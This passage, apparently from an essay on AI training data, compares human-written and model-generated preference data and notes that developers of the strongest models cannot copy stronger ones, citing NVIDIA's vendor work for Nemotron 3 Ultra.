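Human data does not automatically solve these problems, and it did no better than model-made comparisons in Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness tests. But most of the evidence for model-made data comes from developers who could copy models stronger than their own. A developer with the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. It can sample from its own model and keep the responses that pass a check, but where no reliable check exists, it needs people who can recognise or write a better answer. Even the makers of open models buy some of this help. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web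 searches to answer, then had models do the searches.
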